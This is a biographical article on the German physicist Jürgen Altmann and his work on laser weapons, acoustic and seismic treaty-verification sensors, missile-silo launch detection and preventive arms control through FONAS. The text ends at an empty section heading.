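# Jürgen Altmann: a physicist's career in disarmament research

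## How did a physicist come to work on disarmament?

Jürgen Altmann is a German physicist who has worked since 1985 on the scientific and technical side of disarmament. He has built sensors for checking whether states keep their arms treaties, and he has studied new weapons before armies had them to find out how they would affect peace. He did most of this work at Ruhr-Universität Bochum and TU Dortmund, in western Germany. In 2009 he and three other scholars founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). According to ICRAC's profile page *Jürgen Altmann*, he delivered the committee's statement to a UN expert meeting in Geneva in April 2015.

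Altmann's career matters to the debate on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Much of that debate concerns law and ethics, above all whether a machine may decide to kill. Altmann also asks whether two armies with such weapons would have reason to shoot first, and whether anyone could check compliance with a treaty against them. He had taken up the question of shooting first some thirty years earlier, in his work on lasers. His 1986 study of laser weapons has "strategic stability" in its title, as does the 2017 article on autonomous weapons that he wrote with the political scientist Frank Sauer, which is listed in *Publications*, TU Dortmund's list of his group's work.

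### Arms control, verification, strategic stability

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or armed forces. Disarmament is the part of it that reduces or abolishes them. Altmann's case for both starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz described in 1950. No higher authority protects states, so each one arms for its own defence. Its neighbours see a threat and arm as well, which leaves all of them less secure. Mutual limits are one way out. In *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control* (2026), Altmann gives such limits the goals of avoiding war (nuclear war in particular), limiting the damage if war comes, and saving money. He adds that when these goals conflict, avoiding war should take precedence. A small force of unprotected missiles, for example, is cheap but invites an attack.

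Verification means checking that the parties to a treaty comply with it. A state can do this from outside, for instance with satellites, or cooperatively, with inspections or instruments that the inspected state has agreed to. Because armies value secrecy, every cooperative arrangement requires states to negotiate how much the other side may see.

Strategic stability is a situation in which opponents have little incentive to strike first or to build up arms against each other. Between nuclear powers, it rests largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after suffering an attack. When both sides have it, neither gains by attacking. A new weapon can upset this stability by threatening the other side's means of retaliation. A weapon that is both powerful and easy to destroy can also upset it, because its owner has to use it early or lose it.

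### A laser physicist in Hamburg

Altmann was born in Lübeck in 1949 and received his doctorate in physics from Universität Hamburg in 1980, according to IxTheo's library record *Altmann, Jürgen 1949-* and the Toda Peace Institute's *Jürgen Altmann*. His thesis was very probably about measuring gases in the air by laser. VIAF's *Altmann, Jürgen*, a list merged from library catalogues, includes his *Fernmessung atmosphärischer Gase mit einem DF-Laser* ("Remote measurement of atmospheric gases with a DF laser"). The entry doesn't label this work as a thesis, but the title fits a paper he published in October 1980.

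In that paper, Altmann, Lahmann and Weitkamp (1980), in *Remote measurement of atmospheric N(2)O with a DF laser lidar*, measured nitrous oxide, a gas present everywhere in the atmosphere in small traces. Lidar works like radar with light: a laser sends out a pulse, and a telescope collects what comes back. Their laser used deuterium fluoride (DF), which emits infrared light on a number of separate wavelengths. Nitrous oxide absorbs some of these strongly and others hardly at all. If one compares the returns on a strongly absorbed and a weakly absorbed wavelength, everything that affects both alike drops out, such as haze or the brightness of the target, and the difference comes from the gas. In the simplest case, with two wavelengths,

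n = ln(P_weak / P_strong) / (2 × Δσ × R)

where n is the number of gas molecules per unit of volume, the two P are the returned powers (each divided by the power sent out), Δσ is the difference in how strongly one molecule absorbs the two wavelengths, and R is the distance to the target. The factor 2 is there because the light makes the trip twice.

A long path makes a thin gas easier to detect because it contains more molecules. Altmann and colleagues aimed at features of the landscape up to 8 kilometres away and measured 0.29 parts per million of nitrous oxide, or about three molecules in ten million molecules of air. Earlier on-site measurements had given nearly the same figure. This agreement was the main result, because the known background level of the gas served as a test of the method.

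The work probably took place at GKSS, a research centre in Geesthacht near Hamburg. GKSS had a DF lidar, and a later paper in *ARGOS* (Goers, Bisling and colleagues, 1993) lists both of Altmann's co-authors at its address. Other early titles in the VIAF list cover related work: the absorption of DF laser light by sulphur dioxide, a mirror cell that sends a beam through a gas sample many times, and a fast amplifier for infrared detectors. None of this work concerns weapons or sound. Altmann began the acoustic measurements that later took up much of his time only after he had turned to disarmament, as a tool for it.

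### The turn of 1985

The published biographies go straight from Altmann's doctorate in 1980 to his disarmament research in 1985 and give no personal reason for the change. The political situation explains much of it. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Western Europe if talks with the Soviet Union failed. The protests against them grew into one of the largest mass movements in the history of the Federal Republic and peaked in autumn 1983. Scientists took part in the movement, and they had a German precedent. Altmann recalls in *Germany* (2002), a short history of the field, that eighteen leading nuclear physicists signed a letter in 1957 against arming the Federal Republic with nuclear weapons.

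In March 1983 US President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). It was to stop nuclear missiles in flight, in part with laser and particle beams from space, and so make them "impotent and obsolete". Whether this could work was largely a question of physics, so physicists had particular expertise to offer. In September 1985 the physicist Hans-Peter Dürr spoke about SDI at a meeting of the German trade union federation in Düsseldorf. He dealt mainly with the physical and technical requirements that the programme had set itself, and also warned that some of its most publicised aspects might serve as a smokescreen (Dürr 1985).

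American physicists had already applied their expertise to arms policy. In 1968 Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe explained in *Scientific American* why the anti-missile systems of that time could not protect a country from nuclear attack and would lead both superpowers to build more missiles. According to Altmann, such arguments played a role in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their anti-missile defences. He also notes that missiles with several independently aimed warheads went ahead despite the scientists' warnings.

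In 1984 the Volkswagen Foundation, a private funder of research, opened a fellowship programme that turned concern into paid work in Germany. By Altmann's account, a few physicists had by then been active in the scientists' peace movement and had thought about how physics related to war. For some years the money went to fellowships and one-person projects. Altmann does not name the fellows. He started in 1985, which fits the programme well but does not by itself prove that he held one of its grants.

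A physicist's move into disarmament research was more unusual then than it may seem now. Physicists, chemists and biologists in Germany kept their distance from politics, as they did from engineering. Lederer, Nordmann and Reuter (2018), in *IANUS im FiF und darüber hinaus*, describe the founding of a peace research group by scientists at Darmstadt as almost a breach of taboo. Some people thought the idea a contradiction in terms, since research that serves peace has chosen its side before it begins. This objection has some merit for the questions a researcher picks and how serious he judges the dangers to be, but much less for the calculations, which a weapons laboratory can repeat. Altmann himself grants that analysts who want to strengthen their own forces and those who want to prevent war can reach similar technical results.

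### Laser weapons

His first larger study in the new field was *Laserwaffen* (1986), a 93-page report from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt. Its subtitle translates as "dangers for strategic stability and possibilities of preventive arms limitation", that is, limiting weapons before states have them. In the same year he published an article on the offensive capabilities of space-based lasers in the journal *Bulletin of Peace Proposals*.

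The physics begins with the fact that no laser beam stays narrow. Light is a wave, and every part of the mirror that sends out the beam acts as a source. Straight ahead, the waves from all these parts arrive in step and add up. A little to one side, the waves from the far edge of the mirror have a longer way to go than those from the near edge, and where the difference comes to about one wavelength the contributions cancel. The beam therefore spreads into a cone whose angle is roughly the wavelength divided by the diameter of the mirror. This is diffraction, and polishing the mirror better does not remove it. For the place where the beam arrives it follows that

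spot size ≈ wavelength × distance / mirror diameter.

A deuterium fluoride (DF) laser with a wavelength of 3.8 micrometres and a mirror 4 metres across would make a spot 0.0000038 × 2,000,000 / 4 = 1.9 metres wide on a missile 2,000 kilometres away. At the same wavelength, a lidar with a 30-centimetre mirror would make a spot 10 centimetres wide on a target 8 kilometres away. The laser's power is spread over almost three square metres of the missile's skin. At twice the distance, the area is four times as large, so the beam has to stay on the same patch about four times as long to do the same damage, and the missile's engines burn for only a few minutes. A mirror twice as wide would make up for this, but engineers would have to build it to optical precision, carry it into orbit, and keep it pointed to within a millionth of a radian or less.

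Altmann's earlier work carried over almost directly to the study of laser weapons. He had measured how air absorbs light from deuterium fluoride (DF) lasers over kilometres, so he knew the wavelengths, losses and optics at first hand. The US Navy was then testing MIRACL, a high-power DF laser, and the similar hydrogen fluoride laser was a leading candidate for use in orbit. Water vapour in the air blocks much of the light from a hydrogen fluoride laser but far less from a DF laser, and this determines whether a beam from space can reach an aircraft or the ground.

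The American Physical Society set up a study group to assess how far off such weapons were, and asked it for an unclassified report on lasers and particle beams that could inform the debate about SDI. The report appeared in 1987 and found, in Altmann's summary, that crucial parts of the system would have to improve by several orders of magnitude. It also found that weapons in space would threaten satellites, including other weapons in space.

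The second finding is the important one for stability, because a laser too weak to work as a shield could still attack satellites. A shield has to stop thousands of missiles within minutes, and even a few failures mean destroyed cities. Satellites are much easier targets. They are few, they follow orbits that anyone can calculate, and many have delicate optics or solar panels. If both sides had lasers in orbit, each could blind the other's warning satellites and disable its lasers, so whoever fired first would have the advantage. That is one of the most dangerous properties a weapon can have in a crisis. Even a leaky shield could do harm, because it might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, and an opponent who feared this would build more missiles.

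Some people who were not critics of SDI also saw its offensive side. *Morality to strategy*, an American research report, assumed that the technology behind SDI could support offensive weapons equally well and recommended giving such uses more thought. In December 1986, the Los Angeles Times article *SDI, a Two-Edged Sword* listed oil depots, communications facilities and bombers on the ground as possible targets. It also offered some reassurance, since a few lasers made little strategic difference as long as the superpowers had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. The lasers would matter more if most of the missiles were gone, which is awkward for anyone who wants both deep disarmament and a space shield.

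The ABM Treaty already prohibited space-based anti-missile systems, so preventive limits had a basis in existing law. In 1985, however, the Reagan administration had begun to argue for a reading of the treaty that would allow tests of new types, such as lasers. Limiting tests is worthwhile because few commanders will rely on an untested weapon, but it also raises the question of how to check laboratories and test ranges. Altmann returned to this question in a 1994 chapter on verifying limits on research and development, using beam weapons and electromagnetic guns as his cases.

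Around 1990 the United States moved its missile defence programme away from beam weapons and the idea of a complete shield. Altmann counts the scientists' reports and the SDI researchers' own experience among the important reasons. This is plausible, although the end of the Cold War in the same years would have weakened the case for a shield anyway.

Altmann continued to work on lasers afterwards. TU Dortmund lists a 1990 text on an "SDI for Western Europe" and two works from 2008, an article on American missile defence plans in Europe and a study of lasers, millimetre waves and sound as "non-lethal" weapons.

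### Bochum and Dortmund

From 1988 the Volkswagen Foundation funded whole research groups at three universities, and Altmann worked in the one at Bochum, the Bochum Verification Project. Its physicists developed ground sensors for checking limits on tanks and aircraft. Altmann kept his ties to the peace movement, and in August 1988 he wrote about ideas for verifying limits on conventional weapons in the newsletter of the scientists' peace initiative. The article appears in TU Dortmund's *Bochum Verification Project*. In 1999 the work moved to the Experimentelle Physik III group in Dortmund, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Physics and Disarmament, TU Dortmund University*, which lists Altmann as leader of the working group.

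His title there is "PD Dr.". PD stands for *Privatdozent*, a scholar who has the right to teach at a university but does not hold a professor's chair. It requires the habilitation, a second qualification after the doctorate, which TU Dortmund's *Habilitation* defines as formal proof that the candidate can represent a field independently in research and teaching. There is no public record of where or when Altmann obtained his. The German parliament's office of technology assessment, TAB, still called him "Dr." in its 2003 report on military uses of space, which weakly suggests that he obtained it later. That he never held a chair is little indication of his standing, because there were hardly any in his field. In 2002 he named a few professorships as what German disarmament physics needed most.

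He has since retired, though his biographies do not give the date. He still publishes and teaches a lecture course at Dortmund on the physics and technology of verifying arms-limitation agreements.

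## What did his groups at Bochum and Dortmund measure, and why?

In March 1989 NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiations in Vienna on cutting their armies in Europe. They signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990. The treaty text in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (2001), lists five kinds of equipment: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and combat helicopters. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks and 6,800 combat aircraft between the Atlantic and the Urals.

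Under the treaty, teams of inspectors visit declared sites to count tanks. An article-by-article analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists explains the rules for these visits. Inspectors can establish how many tanks a barracks holds on the day they visit, but thirty more could arrive the next morning. The Bochum Verification Project (BVP) studied whether automatic sensors at the gates could cover the time between visits. If inspectors count the tanks once and sensors then register every tank that enters or leaves, the number inside stays known.

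The physicist Bernhard Gonsior hosted the project at Bochum, and he and Altmann set out the idea in a 1989 article on short-range sensors. Such sensors have to distinguish a tank from a truck and work at night and in fog, when cameras fail. They should also reveal as little as possible about other activity at the site, or no army will accept them.

### How to identify a tank by its sound

A tank's engine produces a burst of exhaust noise each time a cylinder fires. Each of the ten cylinders in the German Leopard 1's engine fires once every two revolutions, so the engine produces five bursts per revolution. At 2,000 revolutions per minute, that is about 167 bursts per second, which makes a low hum at 167 hertz (Hz).

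The track adds a second tone. A tank's road wheels roll over a chain of steel links, and each link gives the wheel a small jolt. The number of jolts per second is

f = v / ℓ

where v is the tank's speed and ℓ the length of a link. With illustrative values of 10 metres per second and 0.15 metres, f comes to about 67 Hz. Because the jolts are sharp, they also produce tones at two, three and more times this frequency. A recording of a passing tank therefore contains two series of evenly spaced tones, one from the engine and one from the track.

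A computer finds these series by splitting the recording into its frequencies (Fourier analysis). The track tone alone cannot identify the type of tank, since a tank with links 0.18 metres long produces the same 67 Hz at 12 metres per second. Two sensors placed 20 metres apart along the road provide the speed as well. If the signal reaches the second sensor two seconds after the first, the tank is moving at 10 metres per second, so its links must be 0.15 metres long. The order in which the sensors respond also shows whether the tank is entering or leaving.

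The group tried several ways of matching a signal to a vehicle type, according to the Bochum Verification Project's *Publications of Project Members and Partners*. In 1995 the group published one study that used statistical pattern recognition on ground vibrations and another that used neural networks on sound. In 1997 Altmann classified tracked vehicles by the series of tones described above. In 2002 he and two co-workers compared a neural network with learning vector quantisation, a method that stores a few typical examples of each vehicle type and assigns a new signal to the type with the closest example.

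The Leopard 1's two exhausts complicated matters because the sound from each travels a slightly different distance to a microphone. Depending on the direction, some tones add up and others partly cancel, so the tank sounds different from the front and from the side. Two students, M. Hoffmeyer and A. Hensel, wrote their diploma theses on this effect in 2001 and 2003.

Vehicles can also be detected magnetically, because their steel distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Wolfgang Baus studied magnetic sensors for the project, including superconducting ones. The distortion falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves only about an eighth of it. A magnetic sensor should therefore be right beside the road, where it can confirm that a large mass of metal has just passed.

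### How far the signals carry

Sound from a small source spreads over a sphere, and its pressure p falls in proportion to the distance r:

p(r) = p(r₀) × r₀ / r

where r₀ is any distance at which the pressure is known. Doubling the distance halves the pressure, which lowers the sound level by 20 × log₁₀(2), or about 6 decibels. A tank is thus about 18 decibels quieter at 80 metres than at 10.

Ground vibration weakens faster. Altmann (2005), in *Acoustic-Seismic Detection of Ballistic-Missile Launches for Cooperative Early Warning of Nuclear Attack*, gives typical figures from the project's measurements. When a tracked vehicle passes, the soil's peak speed is several millimetres per second at 10 metres and about 0.1 millimetres per second at 100 metres. Heavy trucks produce about a thirtieth of this, which works out at about 0.003 millimetres per second at 100 metres.

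Soil always vibrates slightly, however. Where the group measured, this background averaged about 0.6 micrometres per second by day and 0.3 by night, and it rose to 1 in a pine forest on a windy, rainy night. The vibration from a tank at 100 metres is well above all these levels, but that from a truck in the forest is only about three times the background, even when the truck's peak is compared with the background's average.

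Wind is worse for microphones because it drowns out the sound of the vehicle. *Vehicle Classification Based on Seismic Signatures with Weighted Intrinsic Mode Functions* (2019) therefore recommends measuring ground vibration outdoors, but adds that the vibrations depend heavily on the local geology. Altmann had the same difficulty in his work with his doctoral student Mathias Pilch. In *Seismic Modelling of Tracked-Vehicle Signals for Monitoring and Verification*, Pilch and Altmann (2018) calculated how layered soil responds to the jolt of a wheel on a track link. Different kinds of waves travel at different speeds and bounce off the layers, so the shape of the signal changes with distance. By 2021 the two had concluded that a tracked vehicle's type would be difficult to identify from ground vibration alone. This result is disappointing after three decades of work, and it is a good reason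 to combine several kinds of sensor.

### The field campaigns

The group needed recordings of real military vehicles, and for those it needed the help of armies.

| Year | Place | Vehicles | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Doksy, Czechoslovakia | Warsaw Pact land vehicles | sound, ground vibration |
| 1989 | Baumholder, West Germany | NATO land vehicles | sound, ground vibration, magnetic field |
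| 1991 | Bechyně airfield, Czechoslovakia | military jets taking off and landing | sound, ground vibration |
| 1992 | Amersfoort, Netherlands | military vehicles, among them Leopard 1 tanks | sound, ground vibration, magnetic field |
| 1995 | Jever air base, Germany | Tornado fighter-bombers | sound, ground vibration |
| 2000 | Meppen, Germany | heavy military vehicles | sound, ground vibration |

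The two campaigns of 1989 took place before the Cold War was over, yet physicists from a West German university were recording the opposing alliance's tanks. Several Czechoslovak researchers, among them J. Málek, M. Pospíšil and V. Rudajev, co-authored both reports. The Baumholder report also names Patricia Lewis, who later directed the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), and A. DeVolpi of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The mixed team was also useful in practice, because sensors for a treaty between two alliances need reference recordings from both, and each side has to believe that the other's are genuine.

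At Amersfoort most vehicles drove on an asphalt road and some on a sandy track about 45 metres away, which made it possible to compare the two surfaces. *Seismic Verification*, a pair of conference talks by Sonntag, Altmann and Wilczek (2019), still used the data 27 years later.

Reinhard Blumrich, who worked on monitoring airfields, used a different technique, triangulation, to locate jets. Several microphones close together show the direction a sound comes from, because it reaches some of them slightly earlier than others. A second group of microphones further away gives a second direction, and the aircraft is where the two lines cross. The Jever recordings also showed how strongly jet noise shakes the ground. On the sandy soil there, a sound pressure of one pascal moved the soil at roughly 10 micrometres per second, a figure Altmann later used.

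For Meppen, computer scientists at Humboldt-Universität in Berlin built a complete sensor station. It had to record both the faint tremor of a distant truck and the shaking from a tank a few metres away, which can be ten thousand times stronger. *Mehrkanalige, hochauflösende Sensorstation für die Klassifikation schwerer Landfahrzeuge* ("Multichannel high-resolution sensor station for classifying heavy land vehicles"), by Hochmuth, Kell and colleagues, describes how the electronics amplified the signal before each measurement by a power of two between 1 and 256, so that it nearly filled the measuring range. The station then stored the measured value with the amplification, much as scientific notation pairs a number with an exponent.

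The station ran for four weeks at the German armed forces' test centre in Meppen without a fault. But noise from its own electronics, about as strong as the natural tremor of the ground, hid faint signals. Hochmuth and colleagues calculated that a monitored line would need a station every 100 metres. They attributed the short spacing to the noise and expected a better design to have a longer range. But Altmann was still assuming about 100 metres between vehicle sensors in 2005, so better electronics alone may not have been enough to allow wider spacing. At 100 metres apart, a 300-kilometre ceasefire line would need 3,000 stations.

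### Did anyone adopt the sensors?

No arms control treaty has adopted the Bochum sensors, although permanent monitoring at a gate had a precedent. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept inspectors and instruments at the gate of one missile plant in the other's country. In 1993, Altmann and the lawyer O. Schäfer drafted a protocol for ground sensors to make it easier for states to add them to a treaty on land vehicles and aircraft, but the CFE states continued to rely on inspectors.

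Timing probably mattered more than any technical shortcoming. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, before the CFE Treaty entered into force, and few governments still feared a secret build-up of tanks enough to pay for thousands of sensors. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, after which the NATO members suspended theirs.

The project had meanwhile found another possible use in UN peacekeeping. Peacekeepers often watch long ceasefire lines with posts on the main roads and perhaps one patrol a day on the minor ones, which leaves intruders plenty of time to cross. In *Sensors for Peace*, published by UNIDIR, Altmann, Fischer and van der Graaf (1998) proposed buried or surface sensors on the minor roads. When a sensor raised an alarm, a patrol would drive out to stop the intruders or at least document the violation. The one important precedent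 was in the Sinai, where the United States monitored two mountain passes with ground sensors from 1976 to 1982 while Egypt and Israel separated their forces.

The researchers also surveyed the people who would have to use the equipment. According to the United Nations' summary of the survey, *Unattended ground sensors*, 114 peacekeepers and defence officials replied, and 90 per cent of them considered ground sensors useful in principle. Only 27 per cent had ever worked with any, mostly in other military operations. Respondents could approve of sensors without committing to buy them, so the 90 per cent figure is weak evidence that a mission would have bought the equipment. The American and British armies already owned such sensors for use in war, which suggests that the obstacle was not the technology. Altmann and his colleagues presented their results to the UN's peacekeeping department in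 New York in April 1997. Lewis, by then director of UNIDIR, wrote in the book's foreword that it was now up to the international community to respond. She was not an independent judge of the project, since she had taken part in its early work.

### Missile silos

The move to Dortmund was gradual, and students at Bochum were still writing theses for the project as late as 2003. By 2005 Altmann was working at Dortmund's Experimentelle Physik III, where he studied a way to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Russia's early-warning system had deteriorated so far that for several hours a day it could not rule out a missile attack. In a crisis, a false alarm during those hours might have led to a real launch. In his 2005 study, Altmann proposed that Russia and the United States bury vibration sensors near each other's missile silos, by mutual agreement. The sensors would keep transmitting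 an all-clear signal as long as no missile took off.

The calculation begins with the rocket engine. The power of the exhaust jet is roughly half the thrust times the exhaust speed, which for the American Minuteman III missile comes to 0.9 gigawatts. About half a per cent of this turns into sound, or 4.5 megawatts. The larger Peacekeeper missile produced about 15 megawatts. The sound pressure at a distance r from the missile is then

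p = √(P × D × Z / (4π × r²))

where P is the sound power, D a factor of up to 4 because the jet radiates more strongly in some directions, and Z the acoustic impedance of air (about 400 in standard units). For the Peacekeeper at 500 metres this gives about 87 pascals. With the conversion figure from Jever, the soil should move at almost 0.9 millimetres per second, more than a thousand times the daytime background. Real launches support the estimate. At 0.30, 0.61 and 1.22 kilometres from a Peacekeeper launch, microphones registered averages of 111, 51 and 29 pascals, so the pressure roughly halved with each doubling of the distance.

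Detecting a launch is therefore easy. Avoiding false alarms is harder, and Altmann wanted fewer than one in many decades. Nearby thunder can be as loud as a launch, but it comes in irregular claps, whereas the noise of a launch rises and falls smoothly. A low-flying jet sounds more like a rocket. To tell them apart, Altmann suggested placing three sensors at each silo, 20 to 40 metres apart, to show where the sound comes from. A missile stays at the same compass bearing and climbs, while a jet moves across the sky.

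Altmann estimated the cost at less than $50,000 per silo, or about $40 million for the roughly 800 American and Russian silos. Launching six early-warning satellites that Russia had already built would have cost $160 million. Sensors could not cover the oceans, so the system would miss missiles from submarines, which can arrive sooner than those from silos. Altmann accepted this limit but argued that silo missiles would remain central to any first strike, at least in the minds of both sides. The system would therefore be useful only as a second check, which is how he presented it. The two governments never built it.

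### Nuclear tests and a salt dome

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has still not entered into force. If it does, inspectors will be able to search the area of a suspected explosion with various sensors, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains. They would listen for aftershocks, the weak tremors that follow an underground explosion as the rock settles. The inspectors' own generators, vehicles and helicopters can drown these out.

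Felix Gorschlüter, one of Altmann's doctoral students, worked on removing such noise. A running engine produces steady tones whose pitch drifts slowly as its speed changes. Over a short stretch of time t, one can describe each tone as

A × cos(2π × (f₀ × t + k × t² / 2) + φ)

where A is its strength, f₀ its frequency at the start, k the rate at which the frequency drifts, and φ its starting phase. Once a program has found the four values that fit best, it subtracts the tone from the recording. An ordinary filter would cut out a whole band of frequencies, and with it part of the aftershock. Gorschlüter completed his dissertation on the method in 2014. Another member of the group, M. Liebsch, studied how the noise of passing jets gets into the ground and disturbs such recordings, according to TU Dortmund's publication list.

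The Gorleben project was about nuclear waste. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wants to be sure nobody secretly tunnels into an underground repository to retrieve it. Germany was exploring a salt dome at Gorleben, in the north of the country, as a possible site. In 2011 the Dortmund group and a Fraunhofer institute in Dresden made several series of measurements there for Germany's support programme for the IAEA. They recorded drills, vehicles and blasting in the exploratory mine to find out what secret digging would sound like. The Dortmund group had sensors both in the mine and on the surface.

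Sonntag and colleagues report that the Dresden equipment had stored all negative values as positive ones to gain a little resolution. Alexander Wilczek, a student at Dortmund, reconstructed the original signals by finding the points where a curve touched zero and flipping every second hump back to negative. He also found that the Dresden sampling rate was about 7 per cent lower than its nominal value. Altmann went on to model how vibrations travel through the salt dome, but Germany dropped Gorleben from its search for a repository in 2020.

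### Sensor verification in 2025 and 2026

The war in Ukraine has revived interest in monitoring of this kind. The European Leadership Network (2025) proposed using seismic and acoustic sensors to detect violations of a future ceasefire. It cites the work of NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute that tracked the fighting in real time in 2022, as evidence that such sensors can reliably locate artillery and missile strikes from very far away. The sensors can also be placed well behind the front or underground, where they are harder to sabotage than cameras or drones. But explosions produce far stronger signals than vehicles do, so a network that registers every shell would still miss a column of tanks driving quietly into a buffer zone. To detect the tanks, peacekeepers would need short-range sensors like those from Bochum.

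Nuclear arms control is moving away from having foreigners on site. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. In *Inspections Without Inspectors*, the Federation of American Scientists recommends checking a future agreement by remote sensing, because Russia opposes intrusive inspections. Sensors at a silo would fall between on-site inspection and remote sensing. They need no resident inspectors, but somebody has to install and repair them at one of a country's most closely guarded sites.

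The equipment has become much smaller. According to HU Berlin's *Verification Research Reports*, the Meppen station contained a full Pentium computer. In a student thesis from the Netherlands, *Vehicle detection and classification using passive multi-modal sensing and TinyML*, Jelsma (2024) combined sound, ground vibration and magnetic measurements in a 527-kilobyte program that identified military vehicles correctly in 87 per cent of cases at 100 metres. A 141-kilobyte version still identified 82 per cent correctly. An error rate of 13 in every 100 vehicles would soon make a running count of the tanks in a barracks worthless, but a peacekeeping patrol could work with it.

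## What is FONAS, and how did its members assess weapons before they were built?

FONAS is an association of German natural scientists who work on disarmament. The letters stand for *Forschungsverbund Naturwissenschaft, Abrüstung und internationale Sicherheit*, the Research Association for Science, Disarmament and International Security. It grew out of three university groups that the Volkswagen Foundation began to fund in 1988 and that Altmann described in 2002. The Bochum Verification Project worked on vehicle sensors. At IANUS in Darmstadt, physicists, biologists, economists and ethicists studied how to keep track of nuclear material and detect biological weapons. At CENSIS in Hamburg, physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists worked on the automatic evaluation of overhead images and on models of military stability. PEASEC, a research group at TU Darmstadt that hosted a FONAS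 conference in 2019, also counts a group in Kiel among the association's origins.

In *Dem Missbrauch von Naturkräften entgegentreten* ("Countering the misuse of natural forces", 2004), Altmann, Liebert and Neuneck explain what these scientists thought they could add to German peace research, which had until then been mostly political and social science. Scientific and technical progress helps to drive the arms race, and much of the fear between states comes from what the other side's laboratories might produce next.

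The groups founded FONAS in 1996 in Bad Honnef, near Bonn, at the conference centre of the German Physical Society (DPG). Altmann co-founded the association and later chaired it. Twice a year it briefed members of parliament, ministry staff and journalists, first in Bonn and then in Berlin. Its physicists had organised sessions on disarmament at the DPG's spring meetings since 1995, and in 1998 the DPG set up a committee on physics and disarmament, which ran the sessions jointly with FONAS. Between 20 and 200 physicists attended, and speakers from industry and government sometimes presented work they would not normally have published. The committee also started a debate about the FRM II, a new research reactor near Munich that runs on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs.

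Altmann has often worked with Götz Neuneck, and both have served as speakers of the DPG committee. According to Pugwash's *Götz Neuneck*, Neuneck trained as a physicist, took his doctorate in mathematics at Hamburg, and was deputy director of the university's institute for peace research until 2019. He has been a speaker of the committee since 2001 and now chairs the council of Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. He and Altmann edited two volumes of scientific papers on disarmament and verification, which the DPG and FONAS jointly published in 1996 and 1998. They also wrote about preventive arms control with Wolfgang Liebert and Jürgen Scheffran, two colleagues from Darmstadt.

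FONAS is still active. UNODA's *Members of the independent scientific Panel on the effects of nuclear war* lists one of its board members, the physicist Friederike Frieß. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), a collection about universities that commit to purely civilian research, includes a FONAS statement.

### Money and professorships

In 2002 Altmann complained that the field depended on funding for one project at a time. Only IANUS had continuous funding from its university and state, and the amount was small. Federal funding for peace research had fallen to zero before the change of government in 1998. The new research minister then funded nine projects with a natural-science component, five of them on preventive arms control, but they ran for little more than a year. From 2002 the money came through the new German Foundation for Peace Research (DSF), which had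 less to spend on projects. Altmann wanted professorships, and suggested that a physics department with a vacancy could widen the job description to include disarmament.

That hardly happened. Hamburg got the first endowed professorship in the field in 2006. In 2019 the German Science Council, which advises the federal and state governments, called natural-science peace research in Germany precarious and noted that the country had once been a world leader in it. A year later, in *Zur naturwissenschaftlich-technischen Friedens- und Konfliktforschung*, Reuter, Altmann and colleagues (2020) counted full university professorships only in Darmstadt and Hamburg, plus a junior professorship in Aachen. They also explained why Altmann's idea of 2002 had been too hopeful. The field spans several faculties, so no single department feels responsible for it, and a department is very unlikely to give up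 a vacant chair for it. All four worked in the field and stood to gain from more posts, but the Science Council had reached much the same conclusion.

Things have improved since. In 2026 Altmann mentioned new professorships in physics and computer science, which he attributed to the faster pace of military technology. Malte Göttsche, who co-authored work with him in 2020, now holds a chair at TU Darmstadt and the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt. In May 2026 the DSF's board elected Göttsche chairman, making him the first natural scientist in that post, according to Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung's *Wechsel im Vorstand der DSF* (2026).

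### A procedure for judging weapons in advance

The reasons for preventive arms control, which Altmann had already considered for laser weapons in 1986, came from the Cold War. The hydrogen bomb, the long-range missile and the missile with several warheads each made the world more dangerous, and once armies had them, it was very hard to agree on reductions.

The parliament's technology assessment office took up the subject in the 1990s in a study by Petermann, Socher and Wennrich, in *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle*, to which the natural scientists contributed. Five groups then developed a common framework in the FONAS projects. It has four steps:

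1. Analyse the technology. What properties would the weapon have, how would its effect travel, and what would it do to a target?
2. Work out the military use. Which targets would armies attack with it, what unusual uses are possible, and what else would it damage?
3. Judge the results against a fixed set of criteria.
4. Design limits, find ways to check compliance, and decide how far the limits have to cover civilian uses.

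Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and preventive arms control*, gives the criteria in full, citing a paper by Neuneck and Christian Mölling from 2001. They fall into three groups:

- Treaties and law: the technology should not endanger existing or planned arms control treaties, break the laws of war, or be useful for weapons of mass destruction.
- Stability: it should not destabilise the military situation, start a technological arms race, or spread to further countries and groups.
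- People and society: it should not endanger human beings, the environment, social and political systems, or infrastructure such as water and power supplies.

The last group applies mainly to peacetime and covers, for instance, what happens when police or criminals get a sensor developed for the battlefield.

One bad result is enough to make limits worth considering. This is a low bar, and Altmann admits that marking a technology good, neutral or bad is somewhat arbitrary. The list is still useful because it makes assessors consider effects they might otherwise miss, and anyone who disagrees with the result can point to the mark they would change.

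### Acoustic weapons

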